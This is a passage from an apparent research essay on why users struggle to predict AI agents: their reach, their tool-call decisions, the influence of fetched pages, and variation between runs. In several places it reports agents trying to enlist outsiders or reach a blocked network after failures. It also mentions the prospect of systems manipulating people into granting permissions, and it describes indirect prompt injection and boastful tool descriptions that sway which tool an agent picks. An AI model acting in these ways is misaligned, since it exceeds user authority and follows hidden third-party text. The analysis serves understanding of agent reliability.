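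Users also extend an agent's reach without meaning to, as the engineer with the AWS login did. If an agent says it could finish the job with access to the calendar, and the user grants it, the calendar was within the agent's reach from the start, through the user. The user may simply want the task done and not think about what else the agent could do with the calendar. Stix and colleagues worry about a stronger version of this, in which highly advanced future systems manipulate poorly informed people into giving them more affordances and permissions.

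### Most reachable actions never happen

It is fair to object that focusing on what an agent can reach exaggerates the problem. A cat-sitter with the keys to a flat could read the owner's letters, but owners sensibly plan around what cat-sitters actually do. Most of the million sequences will never occur. On this view, users need a sense of how the agent tends to behave, and they get that from using it.

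Sharkey and colleagues call a system's tendencies to show one behaviour rather than another its propensities. Their example is GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which usually declined requests for harmful content politely. It could produce such content, and did when users "jailbroke" it with prompts that got around its training. In the notation of the loop, propensities are the probabilities in π(a | h_t), while reach depends on which actions would work if the agent chose them.

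The objection is right that agents usually behave fairly predictably, and nobody could use them if they didn't. The Magentic-One agents tried to enlist outsiders in only a handful of cases, and stopped when the developers prompted them to act differently. But an action that is unlikely at any one step is still possible, and it becomes more likely to occur over many steps. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of doing something its user would have forbidden, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in a 200-step task is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

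A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an agent has run fifty times without sending an unwanted email, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% per run, by the usual rule of thumb (3/n for an event that hasn't occurred in n trials). Even that estimate assumes the next run will resemble the last fifty.

People who protect organisations from their own staff have long focused on what staff can reach. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, notes that CISA and NIST, two US government agencies, and the security centre CERT define an insider threat by a person's access, not their intentions. An employer can look up which doors a badge opens, but not what its holder will want to do next year. The same holds for agents. When the Magentic-One agents tried to reach the real Reddit, the block on the network would have stopped them whatever their propensities were.

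Impressions from everyday use can also mislead because someone who has only watched an agent when everything worked hasn't seen how it tends to act after a failure. In several of the cases above, the odd step came straight after an ordinary one had failed. ChatGPT's code couldn't get at the dataset, the coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, and the Magentic-One agents couldn't log in or couldn't find their way through a website. These are only a few incidents, and people write up incidents because they are odd, so selection may partly explain the pattern. But the pattern does fit how the loop works. An error message becomes part of h_t, and actions that had almost no probability a moment earlier can become likely.

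## When an agent turns to a tool instead of answering from memory

The agents in the cases above did more than people expected, but an agent can also do less, answering from memory when it could have searched. The reply may read much the same either way. In most products the model decides whether to search. The user may see that a search took place, but gets no explanation of why one question led to a search and another didn't.

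### A choice that can hang on one word

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Qwen3-8B, the small open model that Li and Cai tested, starts every tool call with a special marker. When it runs without a separate reasoning phase, it calls a tool if its first token is this marker and answers directly if that token is ordinary text.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change to a request that would change whether a model called a tool. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model called its tool when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They kept only the pairs in which changing the verb changed the model's choice, so the experiment shows that one word can make the difference, but not how often it does. Few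 users would think of "write" as permission to use a tool.

The model seems to have called the tool by default. With neutral wording, the average probability of a call was 0.85. This default came from the product's part of the prompt, which contained role instructions, a description of the tool and a template showing how to format a call. The calls almost disappeared when Gong and colleagues removed the template. When they kept only the template, the model nearly always called the tool, even for requests that asked only for analysis.

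### How often small models choose badly

To say whether a model chose well, researchers need a standard for when it needs a tool. Many earlier studies had people or a strong model label each question, which ignores the fact that a sum can be easy for one model and hard for another. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, let each model's own record decide. They gave model f the same question x ten times without tools and defined the need as

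n_f(x) = 0 if all ten answers were correct, and 1 otherwise.

A tool thus counts as necessary if the model fails even one time in ten without it. The researchers then gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and 817 factual questions from a test called TruthfulQA with a search tool. They recorded whether the model called the tool, and counted a mismatch whenever it called the tool without needing it or needed the tool but didn't call it.

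| Model | Needless calls, arithmetic | Missed calls, arithmetic | Mismatch, arithmetic | Mismatch, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,526 | 140 | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 481 | 581 | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 335 | 1,204 | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 600 | 1,559 | 54.0% | 32.8% |

Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 578 of the 4,000 problems but didn't call it for 140 of them. It also called the calculator for 1,526 of the other 3,422 problems, which it had solved alone ten times out of ten. These unneeded calls made up 78% of its calculator calls. In total, its calculator use didn't match its need on 41.7% of the problems.

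Qwen3-8B's use of tools for arithmetic was a poor guide to how it would use them for factual questions. It used tools too readily for arithmetic, but on the factual questions it skipped necessary searches more often than it made needless ones. It didn't search for 146 of the 215 questions that needed it, and it made 108 needless searches.

The definition is strict. A model that gets a sum right 95% of the time has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of failing at least once in ten runs, so many sums that it nearly always gets right would count as needing a calculator. The average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing one was 26.2% with five runs instead of ten, and 34.7% with fifteen. Missing a needed call matters more than checking an easy sum, which only takes a moment, because it leaves the user with an answer that the model can't reliably produce.

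### Looking for the decision inside the model

Cheng and colleagues also tried to read the decision from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer for each token. They used linear probes. A linear probe takes a hidden state h, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

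One probe learned to predict whether the model needed a tool, and another whether it would call one. The probe for tool calls worked well across most layers and tokens. The probe for tool need worked reasonably well for arithmetic but less well for factual questions, probably because a long sum looks hard, while a hard factual question can look just like an easy one.

The weights w of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles:

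cos(w_need, w_call) = (w_need · w_call) / (|w_need| |w_call|)

The directions for needing a tool and for calling one partly agreed in some of the middle layers. But at the last token of the question, they were nearly at right angles in the late layers, which determine what the model writes next. They were also nearly at right angles in the final layer of a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with a cosine of −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. These models contain information about whether they need help, but the decision to call a tool seems to depend largely on something else. Cheng and colleagues traced individual questions in two models, and in most mismatches the need probe was right but the model did the opposite.

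Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", but "knowing" may be too strong a word. A probe shows that researchers can extract information from the model, but the model may never use it. For arithmetic, the probe might be measuring little more than the length of the sum. The evidence about the call direction is stronger, because pushing the hidden states along it reversed at least 94% of the wrong choices in seven of eight tests, and 66% in the other. They ran no comparable test on the need direction, and they accept that those results are only correlational.

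The need probe was still useful for overriding the model's choices, by forcing some tool calls and blocking others. This reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

Gong and colleagues found a similar direction using their coding requests. In every held-out pair, adding it to the hidden state produced a tool call and subtracting it prevented one. In longer tasks, with 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls, subtracting it stopped only 37% of calls, and adding it triggered a call on 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. The direction still affects the decision in these tasks, but much less of the decision can be read from it.

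None of this helps ordinary users of commercial products, who have no access to hidden states, and asking the model is a poor substitute. When Cheng and colleagues had models first state whether a tool was necessary, the answers on arithmetic correlated only weakly with actual need (0.07 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Llama-3.1-8B answered that no tool was necessary for every factual question. Asking also affected the models' later decisions. After answering, Qwen3-8B changed its decision about using the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems.

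### Questions about last week's news

Small models with a calculator differ from the products people use. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models, each with its maker's own web search, on 400 multiple-choice questions they had written. Half asked for common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half asked about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as outsiders could tell, those dates were after the models' training cutoffs. Every question also offered the option "not enough information".

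A sensible agent would search for the news and answer the rest from memory. To measure the first half of this, Pathirage and Srijomkwan defined a Net Awareness Score:

NAS = (aware − unaware) / number of news questions

A response counts as aware if the model searched and answered correctly. It counts as neutral if the model searched but didn't reach a correct answer, or if it answered correctly for a good reason without searching. Any other response without a search counts as unaware. The score runs from −1 to 1.

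GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.72 and 0.73. They searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge ones. Mistral Small searched for 39 of its 191 valid news questions, about 20%, and got 38 of those right. On 90 others it chose "not enough information" without searching. A user might take that answer to mean that the agent had looked and found nothing. Mistral Small's score is −0.38 if every correct answer counts as well reasoned. It fell to −0.51 after a second model judged the stated reasons and rejected some of them.

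The models searched more often when a question contained a hint about time, such as a year, "recent" or "latest". More than half of the news questions had such a hint. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of the questions with a hint and 82% of those without. The figures were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small. Only one of the 200 common-knowledge questions had a hint, so part of what looks like a model recognising the limits of its memory may be a response to words like "recent". The questions without hints could also have differed in other ways, since Pathirage and Srijomkwan sorted them afterwards and didn't test the same question with and without a hint.

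The comparison between products is less reliable. Each model saw each question once, so the study can't show how often a product's decision to search would vary on the same question. Because of a bug in the test software, GPT-5 mini never received an instruction, given to the others, to search only for current or obscure facts. The software also recorded a search for every Gemini 2.5 Flash response, whether or not one had happened, and its count for Claude 3.5 Haiku was doubtful, so only three products have usable results. Some of the news questions had wrong answer keys or could be answered by guessing. I would trust the very large gap between Mistral Small and the other two more than any exact score.

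*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; updated with tests from August 2026) reports similar search rates for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 288 questions were about things that had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. The models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them. Each model answered the remaining 18 to 36 questions from memory and got all of them wrong. The models also got many questions wrong after searching, mostly because of badly chosen queries and poor sources, and their overall accuracy ranged from 61% to 71%.

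Kale's other 783 questions concerned facts from before the cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 681 of them, or 87%, close to the 91% for new facts. It had answered 243 of those 681 correctly with search turned off, so about a third of these searches were unnecessary in hindsight. But searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made only 33 right ones wrong, so in this case frequent searching helped the user.

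The models also gave a confidence score with each answer, and these scores became less informative once search was available. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A confident tone is therefore weak evidence that the agent has found what it was looking for.

### Searching when it doesn't help

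When asked who will be president of the United States in 2075, models without a search tool often respond that nobody can know, but models with one may search and return a name. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* with 1,188 questions. Half had no definite answer because they concerned the unknown, rested on a false premise or left out something essential. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" doesn't specify whether Georgia is the country or the American state.

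Across nine models, search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the share of responses that correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Web pages mostly record what people know, so a search seldom finds a page explaining that a question has no answer. When the retrieved pages contained only evidence that the question had no answer, the models declined to answer about nine times out of ten or more.

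To find out how many searches were superfluous, Xie and colleagues took responses that were correct and cut the sequence of searches short, one search at a time, to see how few would have led to the same outcome. If a model made k searches for a question, the number it needed was

k* = the smallest t, from 0 to k, for which the first t searches still give a correct response.

Six models averaged 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, about 70% more than necessary. The calculation excludes every question the model got wrong, and those may have involved even more unnecessary searches.

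Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect what the agent does. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, a run of answerable questions, but not a run of unanswerable ones, made the model less likely to hold back on a final question that had no answer. A user who tries out a question in a new chat may therefore learn little about how the agent will treat it late in a long one.

Needless tool use may be partly a result of training. Developers often improve a model's tool use with reinforcement learning that rewards it only for a correct final answer. This doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, and it rewards the model when a call occasionally corrects an answer. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that the number of calls grew by 65% during such training. When they also rewarded efficient tool use, calls fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7%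 in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy on maths problems.

They also compared models on school arithmetic, counting a problem as easy if the model solved it in at least half of eight attempts without tools. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 tool calls per easy problem and 0.20 per hard one. Gemini 3 averaged 0.86 and 0.88. Claude Haiku 4.5 called tools less often for hard problems (0.33) than for easy ones (0.44). Tool use thus varied little with a problem's difficulty and much more with the choice of model.

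For these and two other commercial-grade families, having tools lowered average accuracy on easy problems from 93.2% to 86.4%. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because Zeng and colleagues picked the easy problems using the same runs that served as the baseline, so a few lucky runs would inflate the baseline accuracy. Even so, needless calls can do harm, because their output can distract the model.

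### Instructions and descriptions the user doesn't see

The makers of a product can tell its model when to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by swapping search instructions between three OpenAI models. The instructions came from system prompts that outsiders had extracted from the models and published. The researchers sent each combination of model and instructions the same 1,000 prompts, taken from conversations that users had donated.

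With its own instructions, o4-mini searched in response to 634 prompts. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched for 478, a quarter fewer. GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 searches to 169 when it received o4-mini's instructions. The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. When both models had GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched more than three times as often. A company can change the model or the instructions, and users would notice, at most, different answers.

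Tool descriptions similarly influence which tool an agent picks. An agent choosing between two connectors can judge them only by their entries in the tool list, which the tools' developers write. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. The single addition that worked best was a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and said it "should be called whenever possible". With that sentence added, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one.

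Some of the other edits resembled advertising. Adding that a tool was "actively maintained" gave it an advantage of more than four to one with GPT-4.1, and adding the names of well-known companies helped a little. Even without edits, GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so Faghih and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders.

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier and measured which of two suitable tools a model chose. They don't show that a boastful description makes an agent call a tool when it would otherwise have answered from memory. But if a user has connected two travel services that both book hotels, the agent may choose one because of a sentence in its description that the user never read, or because of its place in a list.

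### Do newer models choose well?

One objection is that much of this evidence concerns weak or old models. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast already searched for nearly all the news questions and almost none of the others, so stronger models should do even better. Amani and colleagues provide the best test of this objection because they ran the same 1,000 prompts through models released between February and May 2026. A language model graded the responses for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5.

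| Model | Prompts for which it searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

For three of the four models, searching clearly improved the answers. Prompts for which a model didn't search scored even higher, between 3.85 and 4.42, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models judge quite well when they can do without a search. They may be right, but those prompts could have been easier, and the models were not also made to search on them for comparison. The grades are also rough, coming within one point of human grades only 67–77% of the time.

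Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat for identical prompts (first column). Searching made its answers somewhat more complete, but slightly less factual and less relevant. A person who switches from one model to the other can't use their experience with the first to predict when the second will look something up.

Even these counts may not describe the apps people use, because they come from programming interfaces, where the models can receive different instructions. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of turns and Claude in under 3%, the reverse of their order in the table. Those conversations also covered different questions and older models, so they don't establish which product searches more. They do show that search became more common over time on all four platforms, so what a user learned last year about when a product searches may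 already be out of date.

Some features of a prompt help predict whether an agent will search. Travel questions led to searches more often than health questions. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a small study of how brands appear in AI search, ChatGPT ran searches for 18 of 23 prompts with a commercial purpose but only 2 of 55 that asked for information. A user who had noticed this pattern, and who knew that words such as "latest" encourage a search, could often make a decent guess. A question like "What does this train cost tomorrow?" would be among the easiest to predict.

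An agent with better judgement about when to search wouldn't necessarily be easier to predict. Even if it searched exactly when its memory was unreliable, a user would have to know what it remembered to foresee its searches. The training cutoff is only a rough guide to that. With search turned off, the four models in Kale's tests answered between 41% and 76% of the older questions correctly, even though all the facts involved predated the models' cutoffs.

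Users can also ask for a search, which probably removes most of the doubt about whether the agent will run one. But they have to suspect that they need it. A user who doesn't know that a company replaced its chief executive last month has no reason to add "currently" when asking who runs it, or to tell the agent to check.

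## How fetched material changes what the agent does next

After an agent searches, its next action depends largely on the results, so to predict its later actions, a user would have to predict the contents of pages they haven't read.

Those pages can contain a lot of text. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, counted the input tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used to answer 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Without web search, the model took in about 100 tokens per question, enough for the question and a short instruction. With search, it took in about 41,000. Some of that text was probably counted more than once, since a model rereads its history at each step, but the question was still a tiny part of the input.

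### One request, several continuations

The earlier question about the 9:15 train was "What does this train cost tomorrow?" The agent's first action, a_0, is a search. The results below are invented for this example.

| What the search returns (o_0) | Likely next action (a_1) | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's fare page | Open the page | €30, valid on this train only |
| A notice that track work has cancelled tomorrow's 9:15 | Search for other trains that morning | The fare for the 10:05, or a question about which train the user wants |
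| Only a reseller's page with last month's prices | Search again, or stop | Last month's price, perhaps with a warning |
| An error message | Try another website | A fare from a site the user has never heard of |

The user typed the same sentence in all four cases, and the model is the same too. The probability of a whole run shows where the difference comes from:

P(run) = π(a_0 | h_0) × P(o_0 | a_0, w) × π(a_1 | h_1) × P(o_1 | a_1, w) × π(a_2 | h_2)

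Here w is the state of the world outside the agent, such as what the railway's website shows at that moment. (If an action changes something, w changes as well.) A user can learn something about the π factors by working with an agent for a while, but can't learn that way whether the railway has cancelled the train. The user also can't use π(a_1 | h_1) to predict a_1 without knowing o_0, because h_1 contains o_0, so uncertainty about the world leads to uncertainty about what the agent will do.

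The user wants some of this. An agent that quoted €30 for a cancelled train would be easier to predict but less useful. Someone who knew about the track work could also have guessed the second row of the table fairly well.

Fetched text keeps affecting the agent after the step that requested it. If the agent opens the reseller's page and then the operator's, both prices are in the history when it writes its reply. The model then has to choose one, and errors are common at this point.

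### Finding the right page and still getting it wrong

Hu and colleagues built a set of tests and tools called TREK to find out why models with web search give wrong answers about changing facts. They took their 144 questions from three existing tests. The hardest, SealQA, supplied 64 that experts had revised until leading models consistently failed them.

With a high setting for reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 70.1% with its own web search. That was the best result among 13 models. It still left 43 wrong answers, and a wrong answer doesn't reveal its cause. The search may have missed the right page, or the model may have had the page and misused it. To separate these, Hu and colleagues examined each failure in steps:

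1. They checked whether the search had returned the pages known to contain the answer, or others with the same information. If it hadn't, a judge model examined the queries. Poor queries put the fault with the model, and good ones put it with the search service.
2. They ran the model again with only the pages that contained the answer. If it failed again, it had misinterpreted the evidence.
3. If it succeeded, they ran it once more with everything the search had returned, adding any missing pages. If it failed this time, they concluded that the other material had distracted it.

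The reruns included cases where the search had failed, so a single wrong answer could have two causes. Before attributing failures to a cause, the researchers excluded cases where the reference answer was wrong. Two human reviewers then checked 94 failures and agreed closely with the automatic labels.

In 88.9% of the reviewed GPT-5.4 failures, the agent made a mistake in using the evidence, while in only 27.8% it failed to find the evidence. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Most of the mistakes in using evidence were distraction by conflicting pages. GPT-5.4's 88.9% is harder to interpret than its 27.8%, because the reruns supplied pages that the original search had sometimes missed. In roughly 72% of GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, the agent had already fetched what it needed.

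A user who correctly predicted that the agent would search and find the right page could still be wrong about its answer. To predict the answer, the user would also need to know what else the search brought back.

Much depends on the search service. GPT-5.4 reached 70.1% with OpenAI's own web search. With other services, the same model did worse than it had from memory alone:

| Search service | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
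|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 16.7% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% | 31.9% |
| Tavily | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Claude's web search | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1% | 42.4% |

Qwen3.8-27B, a much weaker open model, improved with every one of the other search services and did best with Claude's, so those services weren't simply bad. GPT-5.4 may be unusually well adapted to the search tool that OpenAI built for it. Some combinations needed a second model to pass the searches along, which makes the comparison less exact, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points or more. If a company changed its search supplier but kept the same model, users could get noticeably different answers even though the product's name and the "web search" entry on its tool list stayed the same.

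### Competing versions of a fact

When a fact changes, most pages with the old version stay online. A search for the current holder of a record may return last year's holder, this year's, and an article about a slightly different record. One example in TREK is the question of who has won the Album of the Year award most often. Pages from before February 2024 show two people tied at four wins. A newer page lists Taylor Swift as the record holder, but it covers only artists, and the question isn't limited to artists.

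To measure how much such pages matter, Hu and colleagues switched off live search and gave models fixed collections of documents. Every collection included the pages with the right answer. The researchers varied the other documents but kept the amount of misleading material about the same.

| Other pages in the collection | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
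| Outdated pages and pages on a similar question | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus old news with new dates and false pages | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone did fairly little damage, because a model can usually beat them by trusting the newest date. That rule fails when the newest page answers a different question or when somebody has put a new date on old news. (The models fell short of 100% even with only the right pages, partly because some of the reference answers had gone out of date.)

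Dates and web addresses strongly influenced which information the models accepted. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, with the text unchanged, lowered the models' scores by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping the addresses of genuine and false pages lowered them by 23.6 points. The false pages had conspicuous addresses such as totally-real-news.info, so false pages with more plausible addresses might mislead models more often than this experiment suggests.

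When GPT-5.4-mini had to judge each page for relevance and reliability before answering, its accuracy on the collections with false pages and visible addresses rose from 43.1% to 57.6%. The model could evidently spot many of the bad pages, but didn't do so unprompted. The procedure didn't help when the only problem was outdated pages.

Training gives the model one more version of the fact. It makes some answers probable, the fetched text makes others probable, and π reflects both without a separate step in which the model compares its memory with the page. The model's memory is unreliable on recent facts, such as who runs a company this month, and a fetched page can be old, false or about somebody else with the same name.

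Hu and colleagues focus on conflicts between documents, but their comparison of search services also provides evidence about memory. GPT-5.4 answered 70 of the 144 questions correctly from memory, but only 52 with DuckDuckGo. It must therefore have answered at least 18 questions correctly from memory and incorrectly after searching. Chance may account for a few of these, but the most likely explanation for most is that the model relied on fetched pages over a correct memory.

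When search works well, it corrects more answers than it spoils, and in Kale's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 it corrected many more. A model's memory can also distort the search itself. If its training data named a company's former chief executive, the model might put that name into its query and get back pages about the wrong person. The user sees only the final answer and has little chance of telling whether it came from the model's memory or from the pages it fetched.

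### Instructions in fetched text

Fetched text can also contain instructions. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same history. Labels mark which is which, but only training makes the model treat them differently, and training isn't perfect. If somebody has planted an instruction in a page, an email or a file, the agent may follow it as though the user had written it. This is called indirect prompt injection. (In the direct kind, the user tries to override the developer's instructions.)

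An agent sometimes has to follow instructions in the material it fetches. A programmer who asks it to install software, for example, wants it to follow the installation guide, even though a stranger wrote it. The agent has to judge whether each instruction serves the task, and a skilled attacker will try to make a malicious instruction look as if it does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in an internal test, so about one attack in 480 still succeeded. The earlier figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic points out that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. That probability also depends on how many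 of the pages an agent reads contain an attack, and most contain none. But the test attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose methods OpenAI also used in training Astra, so attackers with other methods may succeed more often.

For the user, a successful injection is an extreme case of the general problem. The agent takes a step that makes no sense given the request, because the reason for it is in a page the user never saw. A page can have this effect without containing instructions. The false pages in TREK made false statements but gave no instructions, so an agent that resisted every planted instruction could still have believed them.

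### Why the same request can lead to different actions

An agent can behave differently on two runs even if it reads the same things in both. In the theorem-proving case from Bansal and colleagues, the agent checked its proof on the second run but not the first. They ask whether we can then say that the agent reliably proves theorems. A user who had seen only the second run would probably expect the agent to check every proof.

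Sampling is the obvious cause of differences between runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which should make every run the same.

Even at temperature zero, a model's output can still vary between runs on the same input. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can change with how many other people's requests the server is handling at the time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list this among the reasons for the variation. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. If one of those tokens begins a tool call and the other begins a reply, the two runs have little in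 common from there on.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, removed both sources of randomness from three small models that operate a desktop computer by setting the temperature to zero and using a method of calculation whose results don't depend on the server's load. The share of tasks that a model completed on all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still completed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another.

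The remaining variation comes from the outside world. A page loads a second later, a shop sells out, or a search engine reorders its results. Bansal and colleagues note that an agent's own actions can also change its surroundings, so even a perfectly repeatable model would take a different sequence of steps the next time. Facts change as well. Of the faulty reference answers that Hu and colleagues found in their three source tests, 76% had become outdated. The tools themselves may also have changed since the last run, for example when an MCP server offers a new list of tools.

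The user's wording can also affect whether an agent completes a task. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased requests the way real people type, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments, but kept all the information. Some models still performed well, while others completed noticeably fewer tasks. The same models handled broken tools and reformatted data with little trouble, so changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan" may put a task at more risk than a server error does.

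### How small differences add up

Suppose a task takes five steps, and at each one the agent follows its usual branch with probability 0.8. The probability that it follows the usual path all the way is

0.8^5 = 0.328,

or about 33%. In another 41% of runs it departs from the usual path once, and in the remaining 26% it does so at least twice. A user who has watched the agent do the task once and expects the same again will therefore be wrong about the path most of the time, even though the agent is fairly predictable at every single step.

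The agent would need about a 98% chance of staying on the usual path at each step to follow it in 90% of runs. Over twenty steps, the same chance would keep it on that path in only 67% of runs.

Real agents don't have one fixed probability for every step, and an unusual step may make the next one even more unusual. Many departures from the usual path also matter less than others because paths can meet again, which the calculation ignores. An agent that searches for the railway's fare page and one that types in its address will end up on the same page. Suppose the usual path always leads to the right fare, and the other paths lead to it 85% of the time. The agent would then leave the usual path in about two-thirds of its runs but give the wrong fare in only about a tenth of them (0.672 × 0.15 = 0.10).

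### Measured differences between runs

Rabanser and colleagues measured paths and outcomes separately. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, five times on each task in two tests. GAIA asks for research with a browser, files and code, while τ-bench has the agent change or cancel airline bookings for a simulated customer. For outcomes, they used the score

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

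where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always completes scores 1, and so does one that it always fails, because the user knows what to expect in both cases. Four successes out of five give only 0.36, and three give 0.04.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability across all their measures improved only slightly over two years, while the models became much more capable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a more capable model can find more ways to do a task. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

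In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked more closely at the paths agents take. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

One score compares the order of tools in two runs:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

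If one run searches the email, looks up the contact and creates the event, and another skips the contact lookup, one edit separates them and their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Another score compares the inputs. If two runs create an event with the same date and time but different titles, they share two of four distinct details and score 0.5.

On average, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the inputs 0.69. For vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the inputs scored only 0.52, against 0.72 for clearly specified ones. Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, but this is less striking because many runs were only two or three steps long.

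These models, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and the tasks were simple. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks in OSWorld, where agents operate ordinary desktop software, and found large differences in outcome between attempts at the same task. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time. It completed the other roughly 42% on some attempts but not others, so a user who tried one of those tasks once would have learned little about the next attempt.

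They also compared three models over three attempts, and tested what happened when they made the request clearer or changed how the computer's environment looked in ways unrelated to the task.

| Model | Average success | Success in all three attempts | All three, clearer request | All three, changed appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% | 41.6% |
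| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 35.5% |

GPT-5 succeeded three times running on 45.4% of tasks. With the same 57.6% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only 19% (0.576³). Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, while it completed others almost every time. Users may be able to learn which jobs an agent does dependably, but what they learn may not apply to new kinds of job. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can behave consistently on one task and still lack a coherent strategy across different ones.

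Clearer requests helped all three models, GPT-5 most of all. The researchers wrote these requests using the test's scoring rules, so they knew which details would count. Ordinary users know what they want but may not notice which details they have left out. A simulated user who explained what was wrong after a failed attempt helped even more. With up to five retries, the rate at which Kimi succeeded in all three attempts rose from 35.7% to 63.4%.

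### Which differences matter to the user

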